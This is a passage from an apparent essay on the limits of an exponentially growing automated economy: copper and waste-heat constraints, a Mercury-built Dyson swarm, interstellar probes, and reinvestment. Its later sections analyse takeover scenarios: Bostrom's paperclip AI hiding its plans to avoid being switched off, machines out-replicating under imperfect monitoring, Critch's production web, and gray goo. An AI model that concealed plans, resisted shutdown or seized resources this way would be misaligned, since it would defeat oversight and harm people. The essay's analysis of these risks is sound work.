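| Element | For 100 TW | For 1,000 TW | For 6,000 TW (all land) | Known reserves | Reserves run out at |
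|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.3 | 3.1 | 18 | At most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 490 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | More than all land |
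| Carbon | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | More than all land |

Reserves include only deposits that companies could profitably mine now, so they aren't a fixed limit. Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out after fewer than two doublings of today's power use, but seawater contains far more iodine than the panels need. Caesium is harder to find, but the design uses it only in the layer that absorbs light, and Binder expects engineers could develop a recipe without it.

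Copper is a more serious problem. Geologists estimate that miners might eventually find and extract around 5 to 6 billion tonnes in total. Covering all land with solar panels would take 5.3 billion tonnes, leaving almost none for motors and other machines.

These amounts also cover building the system only once, and Binder designed it to last a year. Even if recyclers recovered 90 percent of the copper from worn-out equipment, keeping panels on all land would take over 500 million tonnes of new copper a year, compared with the 23 million or so that mines now produce. A solar economy of that size would need either nearly perfect recycling or longer-lived equipment, which takes more energy to build.

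### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 19 TW, spread over the whole surface of the Earth, is about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add just under 4 watts per square metre by the usual estimate. Fuels and reactors that released 100 times as much heat as today would therefore warm the planet about as much as that doubling would, probably by around 3 °C.

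Balbi and Lingam use a simpler climate model, which would give only about 1 °C of warming for the same heat. It leaves out effects that amplify warming, such as extra water vapour and melting ice, and they expect it to underestimate the real rise. They take 6 °C as the point at which ecosystems might collapse worldwide, based on models of how extinctions spread between species. Warming reaches 6 °C after nine doublings in their model, but after seven or eight with the usual amplification. A rise of 10 to 12 °C would make large parts of the planet too hot for people and other mammals.

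Fusion fuel is abundant, but waste heat would limit growth long before the fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the heavy hydrogen in seawater could fuel 28 to 32 doublings of energy use, but that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point after about 14. They start from the average temperature at which the Earth radiates heat into space, about −18 °C. Starting from the average surface temperature, about 15 °C, would bring boiling one doubling sooner.

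Solar power adds less heat because the Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The planet reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, so perfectly black panels would add only that share to the heat absorbed. Balbi and Lingam conclude that solar power could cause as little as 0.3 watts of extra heating per watt supplied, but this assumes that panels turn all the light into electricity.

A panel with 25 percent efficiency absorbs four watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity. On average, the Earth would have absorbed 2.8 of those watts without the panel, so the extra heat is 1.2 watts. A nuclear power station releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, counting the heat from using the electricity. Solar panels could therefore supply about 1,600 TW before they warmed the planet as much as doubled carbon dioxide would, compared with about 630 TW for nuclear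 power. This gives solar power room for a little over one more doubling than nuclear power. The advantage would be larger for panels on dark ground and smaller for panels on bright desert sand, which reflects more light.

### Land and food

Binder's panels would supply 40 watts per square metre, so they would have to cover about 475,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Spain, to supply today's 19 TW. Covering the Sahara with them could supply about 370 TW, just over four doublings from today's level.

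If power use doubled every year, panels would cover 5 percent of the world's land after four years, 10 percent after five, 20 percent after six, 41 percent after seven and 82 percent after eight. Farms and pasture now occupy about a third of the land, so the conflict with food production would begin long before the land ran out and would become severe within two or three years. Panels would also compete for land with forests and other wild places.

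The figure of 6,000 TW for all land is also too high, because it assumes that Siberia and Antarctica are as sunny as a good solar site. Covering the oceans with floating panels as well would allow fewer than two more doublings, and the shade would damage marine life.

People who wanted to keep farms, wild land and a tolerable climate would have to stop after perhaps five or six doublings on Earth, though physical limits allow more. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, consider solar collectors in space the obvious next step.

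### Taking Mercury apart

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. The most practical version is a swarm of collectors, each in its own orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose building one out of Mercury, which is about 70 percent metal, has weak gravity and gets sunlight nearly seven times as strong as the Earth does.

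Robots would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels would power mines and electromagnetic launchers that threw material into space, where factories would turn it into thin mirrors that focused sunlight onto heat engines. These collectors would send power back to Mercury, so that the launchers could throw up more material for more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg make four main assumptions:

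- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector arrives at Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into lifting material, while the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
- Processing the material and putting the finished collectors into orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,000 watts and delivers 3,000, of which 300 are available for lifting material off the planet. Launching a kilogram from Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so 300 watts can launch just over a tonne a year. Half of that tonne becomes collectors, which weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so each square metre supplies the lifting energy for about 135 more every year.

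With such a large energy surplus, the five-year processing time limits how fast the work can go. The finished swarm would cover 4.2 × 10²² square metres, about 55 doublings from the first square kilometre. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the project takes 31 years, an average of just under seven months per doubling, and dismantles most of the planet in the last four years.

Starting from a single small factory would take a few more doublings. A 100-tonne seed, the size of NASA's proposed lunar factory, would have to double about 62 times to match Mercury's mass.

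But capturing the Sun's output wouldn't take a whole planet. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the collectors would weigh as much as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of the area to be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would weigh about 8 grams per square metre if made of iron. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the pressure of sunlight would become a problem only near or below 0.8 grams per square metre. Collectors averaging 39 grams per square metre, including struts and engines, would need only 1 percent of Mercury.

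A complete swarm would block the Earth's sunlight, but whoever controlled it could leave a gap for that light and lose less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

### Gravity and heat

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Humanity would take 3 billion years to use that much energy at today's rate, but the Sun produces it in about 80 minutes. Taking the Earth apart would use about a week of the Sun's output. Gravity therefore matters mainly at the start, when there are few collectors.

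Heat is a bigger problem. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, nine times as much energy goes into processing and losses as into lifting, and most of it becomes heat. If the machines released all of this heat at Mercury's surface during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C, more than twice as hot as the Sun's surface, to radiate it away.

Most of the processing would therefore have to happen in space, where factories could spread out, but the launchers would still heat the planet. If they wasted as much energy as they put into the material, and the planet's surface had to stay at or below 700 °C, radiating the waste heat would take well over 10,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core but don't include it in their timetable.

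There are two ways around this. One is to use more efficient launchers. If they wasted only a tenth as much energy as they put into the material, they would produce about half a megajoule of heat per kilogram. That would warm rock by several hundred degrees, so the departing material could carry the heat away. The other is to make thinner collectors, which need less material. Lifting only 1 percent of Mercury with the less efficient launchers would take about 250 years at the same surface temperature.

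The collectors must also shed heat, and running them cooler takes far more material. The share of sunlight that an engine can't turn into work is proportional to the temperature of its radiator, but the heat radiated per square metre is proportional to the fourth power of that temperature. Halving the wasted share therefore takes 16 times the area to radiate the same amount of heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the same factor for mass and concludes that builders would probably settle for fairly warm collectors that convert tens of percent of the sunlight. Improving the efficiency from a third to the theoretical maximum of about 95 percent would add only one and a half doublings.

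### Probes and the speed of light

Once an economy used all of the Sun's output, it would have to spread to other stars to keep doubling its power supply. The usual proposal is a self-replicating probe, a small spacecraft that would land on an asteroid or planet and build a factory to make more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the part that copies itself could weigh 30 grams. They compare it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a large structure using sunlight. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design that would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

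Most of a probe's launch mass would be the rocket that slowed it down at its destination. Stopping the 30-gram payload from half the speed of light would take a 31-tonne fission rocket. With fusion rockets, sending probes to every galaxy they could reach at 80 percent of the speed of light would use the swarm's whole output for six hours, or for 11,400 years if each payload were 500 tonnes.

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If they gave off as much light on average as the Sun, using all of them would allow 38 doublings beyond the Sun's output. Probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, which would allow another 32 doublings if they were similar to the Milky Way. Going from today's power use to the output of every star that probes could reach would take about 114 doublings. These could not all happen at a rate of one a year, because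 even light takes tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy.

Exponential growth must therefore end much earlier. If the frontier moves outwards at the speed of light, then after t years it encloses a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume of the sphere, and so the number of stars inside it, increases with t³. Its growth rate is

3/t per year

which is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before. Once the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick, the number of stars increases only with the square of time.

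Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how far an economy can spread before a given growth rate becomes impossible. Growth of 1 percent a year could continue until the frontier was 300 light-years away. For an economy that doubles every year, the same formula gives 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Such an economy would have to slow down almost as soon as it was using all of the Sun's output. More efficient machines could help, but each halving of the power needed allows only one more doubling.

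### Delay or failure

Some of the problems critics raise would only delay these schemes. Critics point out that mining, refining and transport might take much longer than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. The pair's calculation also leaves out the mass of the mines, launchers, refineries and robots.

The construction-lag formula, λ·e^(λτ) = r, gives a rough idea of how much these factors matter. Here τ is the five-year processing time, and r is the 135 square metres of new collector that each existing square metre could supply with lifting energy every year. The formula gives 39 years for the whole project, compared with 31 in the simulation.

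| Assumptions | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|
| As in the scheme | 39 years |
| Equipment and collectors together weigh ten times as much as the collectors | 62 years |
| Processing takes ten years instead of five | 70 years |
| New collectors per unit of power fall a thousandfold | 440 years |

Even if the errors are very large, the swarm still gets built, but it takes centuries instead of decades. That delay matters a great deal to anyone planning such a project.

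Missing elements might also only delay growth. Mercury may not have enough of the materials that solar cells need. *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014) reports that a "steampunk" design was checked for this reason, in which iron mirrors focus sunlight on boilers that drive turbines. It would still need working fluids and control electronics, but in much smaller quantities than the materials needed for a swarm of solar cells.

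A related objection is that a shell around the Sun would be unstable. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) replies that this objection wrongly assumes a rigid, hollow sphere. A swarm of separate orbiting objects would need constant steering to avoid collisions, but no part of it would have to hold up the rest.

If one copy in ten never worked, the 100-tonne seed would need about 66 rounds of copying instead of 62 to reach Mercury's mass. But if every machine inherited the same fault, or errors built up over generations faster than the machines could correct them, growth might stop.

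Small changes in the assumptions affect the probes more than the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest parts of their design. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that with 500-tonne payloads, a fusion reactor 45 percent less efficient than they assumed would stretch the launches from thousands of years to a billion. At the speeds the probes would travel, even a tiny grain of dust could destroy one. Dust can be millions of times denser inside the galaxy than between galaxies, so probes would need shielding or would have to travel more slowly.

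A lack of closure, meaning that the machines cannot make all their own parts, is the problem most likely to prevent the whole scheme. If machines on Mercury could make all but a millionth of their own mass, converting the planet would still take about 330 trillion tonnes of imported parts. That is over 3,000 times the mass of material that people now extract from the Earth each year. Using only 1 percent of Mercury would reduce the imports to about 33 years' worth of that extraction, which is still far too much to launch from the Earth.

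The machines would therefore need full closure, and no existing design shows how to achieve it in space. Armstrong and Sandberg infer that full closure is possible from the fact that living things copy themselves and from their own expectation that people will be able to automate any possible task. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that NASA's lunar factory study was "ancient by now" and that the field needed better designs for factories that could get all their materials in space.

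## Why output might be reinvested instead of consumed

Matter and sunlight limit how large an automated economy could become, but its owners would help decide how quickly it grew. They could use each year's output to build more machines or spend it on houses, holidays and medical care. People now consume most of what the economy produces, so it isn't obvious that they would give up consumption for growth.

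### The saving decision

Suppose an owner can either consume a unit of output today or invest it at a growth rate of 0.59 per year, Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy with construction lags. After a year, an invested unit becomes 1.8 units. This gain favours investing, but less strongly if the owner expects to be much richer next year, because an extra unit will benefit them less then.

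In the saving formula that Binder uses, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. People may also discount the future because they are impatient or fear they won't live to see it, which ρ measures. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at a rate of ηg + ρ. Owners do best when this equals the return on investment, λ:

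ηg + ρ = λ

Solving for g gives Binder's formula, (λ − ρ)/η. The results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* match a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. These values lower growth from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so owners reinvest just over half of what remains after replacing worn-out machines.

The risk of war or expropriation would lower the share of output reinvested. If that risk seemed high enough to raise the discount rate ρ to 0.3, growth would fall from 0.32 to 0.19 a year, and the economy would take 3.6 years to double. If ρ reached 0.59, the economy would stop growing.

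Owners who reinvest more of their output now can consume more later. Suppose two owners start with equal factories that would grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year if all output were reinvested. One owner reinvests half of the output and the other reinvests 80 percent. The second owner consumes less at first, but consumes more than the first after 3.8 years and over four times as much after ten.

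A high return doesn't guarantee a high rate of saving. It rewards people for waiting but also makes them richer, so they can consume more now. As Trammell and Korinek point out, the effect also depends on who gets the income. People who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live on capital, so automation could raise saving by moving income from workers to owners of capital. But if retirees hold most of the capital, they may prefer to spend it.

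Trammell and Korinek also show that if machines kept getting better at making machines, lower saving couldn't cancel out the acceleration as long as η stayed below some fixed limit. Lower saving could stop the acceleration only if η kept rising as people got richer, until they were so satisfied that even enormous gains in consumption were hardly worth waiting for.

Nobody knows whether people would reinvest output instead of consuming it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an automated economy, since an arms race would raise saving and attractive new consumer goods would lower it. But even fairly low saving would allow fast growth by today's standards. Ignoring construction lags, energy supply in the paper's model of the transition from today's economy doubles in under six years even if people consume 80 percent of GDP.

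### Competition between owners

The formula describes a single owner with no rivals. Binder gives the example of two countries that start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 per year. The first reinvests all its output, while the second reinvests half and so grows at 0.4. After two years, the first country's output is 5 times its starting level and the second's is 2.2 times, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The ratio would be 7 to 1 after five years and 55 to 1 after ten.

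The second country is much richer than it was, but it may worry more about its neighbour. Military power depends on industrial output, and a fully automated economy could build weapons without workers. Each country might prefer that both consume half their output, but each would be safer if it reinvested more, whatever the other did.

According to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast page, having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. That seems too strong if the growth comes from copying existing machines. A country with twice as many machines of the same design can build twice as many drones, but not necessarily better ones.

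The lead might also be temporary. Suppose each country has enough land and sunlight for five doublings of output. The first country reaches this limit in 4.3 years, when its output is nearly six times the second's. Its growth then stops, and the second country catches up about four years later. The first keeps its advantage only if it uses those years to take its neighbour's territory or to claim resources in space before anyone else can reach them.

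Competition can raise the average rate of reinvestment even if nobody changes the share they reinvest. Suppose 1 percent of capital belongs to people who reinvest everything and the rest belongs to people who reinvest half. With the same growth rates, the first group owns half of all capital after about 11.5 years. Its heirs might spend the money, which would slow or reverse the process.

### When machines multiply at people's expense

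Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar selection argument to the machines themselves. In their model, people own the firms and the electricity and decide how much power each machine gets. The software determines how the machine divides its output. The machine first makes a set number, h, of copies of itself and uses any remaining capacity to make consumer goods.

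The supply of electricity is fixed, so the economy can't grow without limit. Each machine lasts for one round of production, so it has to make one copy of itself to keep the number of machines constant. Suppose there are H machines and total output is 400H/(H + 100). The table shows how much output is left for people.

| Machines | Total output | Replacement machines | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
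| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People are best off with 100 machines that each make one copy and one unit of consumer goods. Then a copying error produces a few machines that each make 1.1 copies (h = 1.1) and only 0.9 units of goods. Their copies inherit the error.

If buyers can see exactly what each machine's software will do, the market can stop faulty machines from spreading. Nobody pays for a machine that copies itself too often, so its owner can sell only the 0.9 units of goods it makes. The electricity to run it costs as much as one unit, so the owner leaves it unplugged.

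If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty ones sell at the normal price and get the normal amount of electricity. Their numbers rise by 10 percent in each generation. Starting from one in a million, they would match the original machines in number after about 145 generations. The only stable outcome is the one in the bottom row of the table, where machines use all the electricity to replace themselves and people get nothing.

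People in the model could still switch the machines off, but no single firm would gain by doing so. A government might shut down the whole stock and start again with good machines, but the model doesn't include one.

Ely and Szentes's main result covers the case in between, where buyers get a reading of how many copies a machine made but the reading contains some error. They prove that the good outcome is unstable however accurate the readings are, unless they are perfect. Even if buyers destroy every copy whose parent gave an abnormal reading, a faulty machine multiplies by at least

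h × (the probability that its reading looks normal)

in each generation. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 10 percent either way, with the largest errors the rarest. A machine that makes 1 percent too many copies then has only about a 0.5 percent chance of giving an abnormal reading. The result is 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, so its descendants slowly spread.

The proof doesn't show how long the takeover would take, and in this example it would be very slow. Machines that started as one in a million would need about 2,800 generations to equal the rest in number. If the readings were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading error would need more than 270,000 generations.

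The result also depends on how measurement errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the maximum. If all errors up to 10 percent were equally likely, the same faulty machine would have a 5 percent chance of detection. Its numbers would then shrink by about 4 percent per generation, and the market could contain it.

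Accidental copying errors should also be easy to catch, because a factory can compare each copy's code with an approved original without understanding either. That check wouldn't help if AI systems were designing new software for their successors, since there would be no original to compare it with. Ely and Szentes intend their model to cover AI that helps to train AI, and the model is more worrying in that case.

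Output could be reinvested even if the machines don't want anything. In Ely and Szentes's model, a machine spreads because it makes slightly more copies than the others. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, discuss Dan Hendrycks's more ambitious argument that natural selection will give AI systems instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

### An economy that sells only to itself

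In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces its workers and then its chief executive with machines because they are cheaper. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys its shares. Eventually the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

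If every company went the same way, the economy could still build mines, railways and robots, and its output could keep growing without benefiting anyone. In Alexander's simplified example, one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other for ever, even if nobody else wanted either product.

Such a loop is mathematically possible. The steel-and-machines economy used earlier to explain the Von Neumann growth rate is nearly one, and it grows at 0.7 per year without selling anything to consumers. It is harder to explain why anyone would pay to set one up, an objection Alexander raises himself. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people own the shares at the end of the chain. A rich person could finance a closed loop but would have little reason to.

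Alexander thinks output could accidentally be reinvested instead of consumed if there were, say, a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a consumer, and each layer served the next slightly badly. But a company that wastes money on things its customers don't want tends to lose those customers, so the errors wouldn't necessarily add up.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised a more practical objection, asking "who is buying a car every other day?" if the economy doubled every month.

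Most of the output of a fast-growing economy would be capital goods, such as smelters and robots, rather than consumer goods, such as cars. Investment is a form of demand, so if machines produce 100 units and their owners consume 20 and invest 80 in new smelters and robots, all 100 have been bought. All the output could still be bought if wages fell, because the income from selling it would go to the owners of machines instead of workers. The mix of goods would change, since the owners would decide what to buy.

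This answers the objection as long as owners want to invest, but investors seeking a profit eventually need someone to buy the final product. If they built smelters and the customers never came, the boom would end in a crash.

People could probably find uses for several doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care would take more. But after 20 doublings, output would be a million times today's. Alexander suggests people might order glacier water from Pluto, but it's hard to imagine how the same few billion people would use it all.

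Growth would continue beyond that point only if owners wanted something other than ordinary consumption. Another reader of Binder's series suggested arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, neither of which has an obvious upper limit. The first reader replied that these were specific scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy. That seems right for the later doublings, but the first few don't depend on such scenarios.

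### Choosing slower growth

A society that wanted slower growth could tax the return from capital. Under the saving formula, with λ at 0.59, ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, a 50 percent tax would reduce growth from about 0.33 to 0.13 per year and increase the doubling time from about two years to just over five. An 83 percent tax would stop growth, provided the government spent the revenue on consumption instead of building factories.

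Governments could also give every citizen shares in the automated economy, as Alexander hopes. If people who now live on wages kept their present saving habits, they would spend more of the income from these shares than today's capital owners would. A government could also limit construction directly.

Binder doubts that such limits could stop the build-out, because companies could build elsewhere. If the United States gave up the robots, China could soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder concludes that some country would accept it, because the potential profits would be enormous.

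On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, and only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where five towns approved outright bans and four banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Voters worried about noise and about how much electricity, water and land the data centres would use.

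These votes can stop individual projects. Stimson's *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban* reports that voters in the California city approved the ban and the developer withdrew a proposal that would have brought in $5 million to $7 million a year in tax. So people sometimes reject growth even when it would bring in money. They may also act too late to stop a project. Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reports that Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require public approval for large tax breaks, but a $15 billion project was already under way there.

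The November results probably overstate how often voters would refuse, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they already have support. But opposition extends beyond those towns. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of people opposed AI data centres in their own area. It also cites an estimate that over 1,500 data centres are in development, and President Trump's 2025 order to speed up construction by easing federal regulation.

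People can also oppose a local data centre without opposing growth. Someone who objects to the noise may be happy to use AI that runs in another state. If the rejected projects move there, Binder's argument holds. National politics could make moving harder, since two members of Congress have proposed a nationwide moratorium. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that the governor-elect of Texas had called for a pause there until the legislature could pass restrictions.

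A town that limits the size of data centres could still host a great deal of automated labour. On Binder's figures, a 25-megawatt data centre could power about 2,000 servers, which could replace roughly 270,000 workers if AI could do their jobs.

Voters may also have less influence after full automation than they had in the votes of 2026, which took place in a country that still depends on its people. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that got its revenue and its army from machines would not need them.

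None of this shows whether competing countries would hold back. An Ohio town that bans data centres doesn't have to fear an attack from the next town, and it can buy whatever the next town produces. A country that gave up automated industry could count on neither. If a country with 1 percent of world output grew at 0.59 per year while the rest of the world grew at 3 percent, its output would equal that of all other countries combined in about eight years.

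A country that small could not grow so fast alone, because Binder's rate assumes an economy that already makes everything it needs, in the right proportions. It would have to import chips and machine tools at first, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. An agreement among a few suppliers might delay the build-out for years, even if many other governments wanted it. But the suppliers would have to keep refusing, because a country that broke the agreement after ten years could then grow as fast as one that had never joined.

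## How production could run on against human wishes

Countries that refuse to sell chips to an automated factory can stop it only while it still needs their chips. Workers can likewise stop a multiplier by leaving, because it still needs their labour. FANUC's most automated lines can reportedly run alone for up to 30 days, so if everyone left, production would end within about a month. An exponentiator needs no workers and, once it makes all its own parts, no outside suppliers. People who wanted to stop it would have to switch it off, cut its power or take it apart.

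The owners of automated production could normally stop it. Writers have described three ways they might fail: the machines follow an order that has no end, automated companies slip out of everyone's control, or tiny replicators escape and feed on living things.

### An order without an end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it is much better than people at planning and engineering. More machines would make more paperclips, so it acquires steel, energy and factories. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it hides its plans or removes their means of stopping it. Eventually it turns everything it can reach, including the land and materials that people need to live, into paperclips and equipment for making them.

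Bostrom calls the general problem **infrastructure profusion**. According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to part of his book *Superintelligence*, this happens when an AI pursuing some goal turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. The goal needn't involve manufacturing. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI turns the solar system into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

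A paperclip company with human staff could not follow an order to produce forever, because it depends on other people. It would soon fill its warehouse, run out of money and close. Machines that can build their own mines, power stations and replacements could keep following the order long after anyone wanted paperclips.

A fixed target may not solve the problem. Suppose a system is told to make exactly ten paperclips and is 99.9 percent sure that it has. Its camera could be faulty, so another check might raise that to 99.95 percent and a further one to 99.975. If the system's only goal is to maximise the probability that ten paperclips exist, every check is worth making, however many resources it uses. The system never has a reason to stop, so it might build a great many cameras to keep checking.

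The argument works only if the system gives no weight to the resources it uses. Suppose finishing the job is worth 1 and the system starts with a 0.001 chance that it hasn't finished. Each check halves that chance and uses resources worth 0.0001. The first three checks are worth 0.0005, 0.00025 and 0.000125, but the fourth is worth only about 0.00006, so the system stops after three. It would also stop if its goal required only 99 percent certainty. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons as another way to make infrastructure less worthwhile. For example, a factory that takes a year to copy itself can't help fill an order due within a week.

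Goals need not be unbounded, and most orders that people give aren't. It is harder to be sure that a system has the goal its makers intended. One reader in the group proposes the order "make 10 paperclips and then do nothing", without disturbing the world, and argues that an AI able to understand the first part could understand the rest. This is a fair point about understanding, but Bostrom worries that an AI could know what people meant and still pursue a different goal.

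The paperclip system gathers resources because they help it fill the order, and it would do so for almost any goal that more resources could serve without limit. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that being clever is different from wanting power, and that the urge to dominate is a product of primate evolution, but the system gathers resources without any such urge.

Runaway production can happen without a highly intelligent AI. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which a network of automatic factories keeps producing after a war because nobody can get word to it that the war is over. Each factory has a fixed territory, but the network has no overall limit.

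Machines that copied themselves for long enough might not keep making paperclips. The computer scientist Venkat Arun points out that some central authority would have to enforce the order to make them. Without one, a machine that put slightly more energy into copying and slightly less into paperclips would leave more descendants, as in Ely and Szentes's model.

### Companies that need only one another

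The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story with no single culprit in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It goes roughly like this:

1. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated ones can negotiate fastest with one another, so they increasingly trade among themselves.
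3. Automated companies in materials, construction, power and manufacturing come to supply everything the others need. Critch calls this network a **production web**.
4. The web sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that it harms them. Regulators can't follow its transactions.
5. Its activities use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By the time people agree that this has to stop, they depend on the web for their basic needs.

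Critch then changes the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company next replaces its slowest people. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Repairing or closing a single company would therefore not be enough to prevent that ending.

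The web resembles Scott Alexander's economy that sells only to itself, but Critch also explains why people can't simply turn it off. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, compare people in this position to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

Their real-life example of harm without a culprit is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. This shows that programs can together do damage that none of their owners intended. But people could reverse the damage because they still controlled the exchanges.

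A weak point in the story is that it needs software with subtly wrong goals in company after company, as well as competition. A company whose software really served its shareholders could be as automated and as fast as its rivals and still stop when the shareholders told it to. In Critch's version, the software has learned its goals by imitating successful businesses, and nobody can read or check those goals.

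Harm could build up even if the software served shareholders perfectly. Suppose 1,000 companies can each earn their owners $10 million from an expansion that does $20 million of damage to the water supply, and the damage falls equally on the owners of all 1,000. Each group of owners bears only $20,000 of the damage from its own company's expansion, so every company expands. As a result, each group gains $10 million and loses $20 million.

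Governments already deal with a similar problem when they limit pollution. Critch and Russell recommend similar limits for algorithms, and mention lead in food, which no customer could detect in a single meal but regulators can test for. The production web would keep running against human wishes only if governments also failed to restrain it, perhaps because countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones.

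If the web were a multiplier, it would still need human labour, so people could strike and the companies would have to bargain with them. If the web could reproduce itself without that labour, people would lose this power and have less time to reach agreement. A web that occupied 3 percent of a country's farmland and doubled every year would need nearly all of that farmland after five years.

### Replicators in the wild

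Eric Drexler, a pioneer of molecular manufacturing, described the best-known kind of runaway replication in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Microscopic machines could spread on the wind, outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This is called **gray goo**, although the machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler's point was that machines could defeat living things and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

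The replicator would have to escape from a laboratory, or someone would have to release it. It would then take carbon and energy from plants and animals, copy itself, and spread faster than people could destroy it. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimates that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He calculates that its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in just over two hours, if heat and the time needed to spread around the world are ignored.

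Heat would end the replicators' exponential growth long before they had consumed all living matter. Freitas assumes that building replicators releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and a planet can lose that heat to space faster only by getting hotter. If the replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would give off enough heat to warm the surface by 19 °C when they weighed 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 percent of all living matter. To keep the temperature from rising further, they could then build only a fixed number of tonnes per second, so growth would become linear with about 17 doublings still to go.

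The table shows the shortest time that the last doubling could take for a given amount of warming. The middle column contains Freitas's results.

| Warming | Freitas's figure | With heat limited to the energy in living matter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 20 months | 4 months |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 39 °C | 7 weeks | 9 days |
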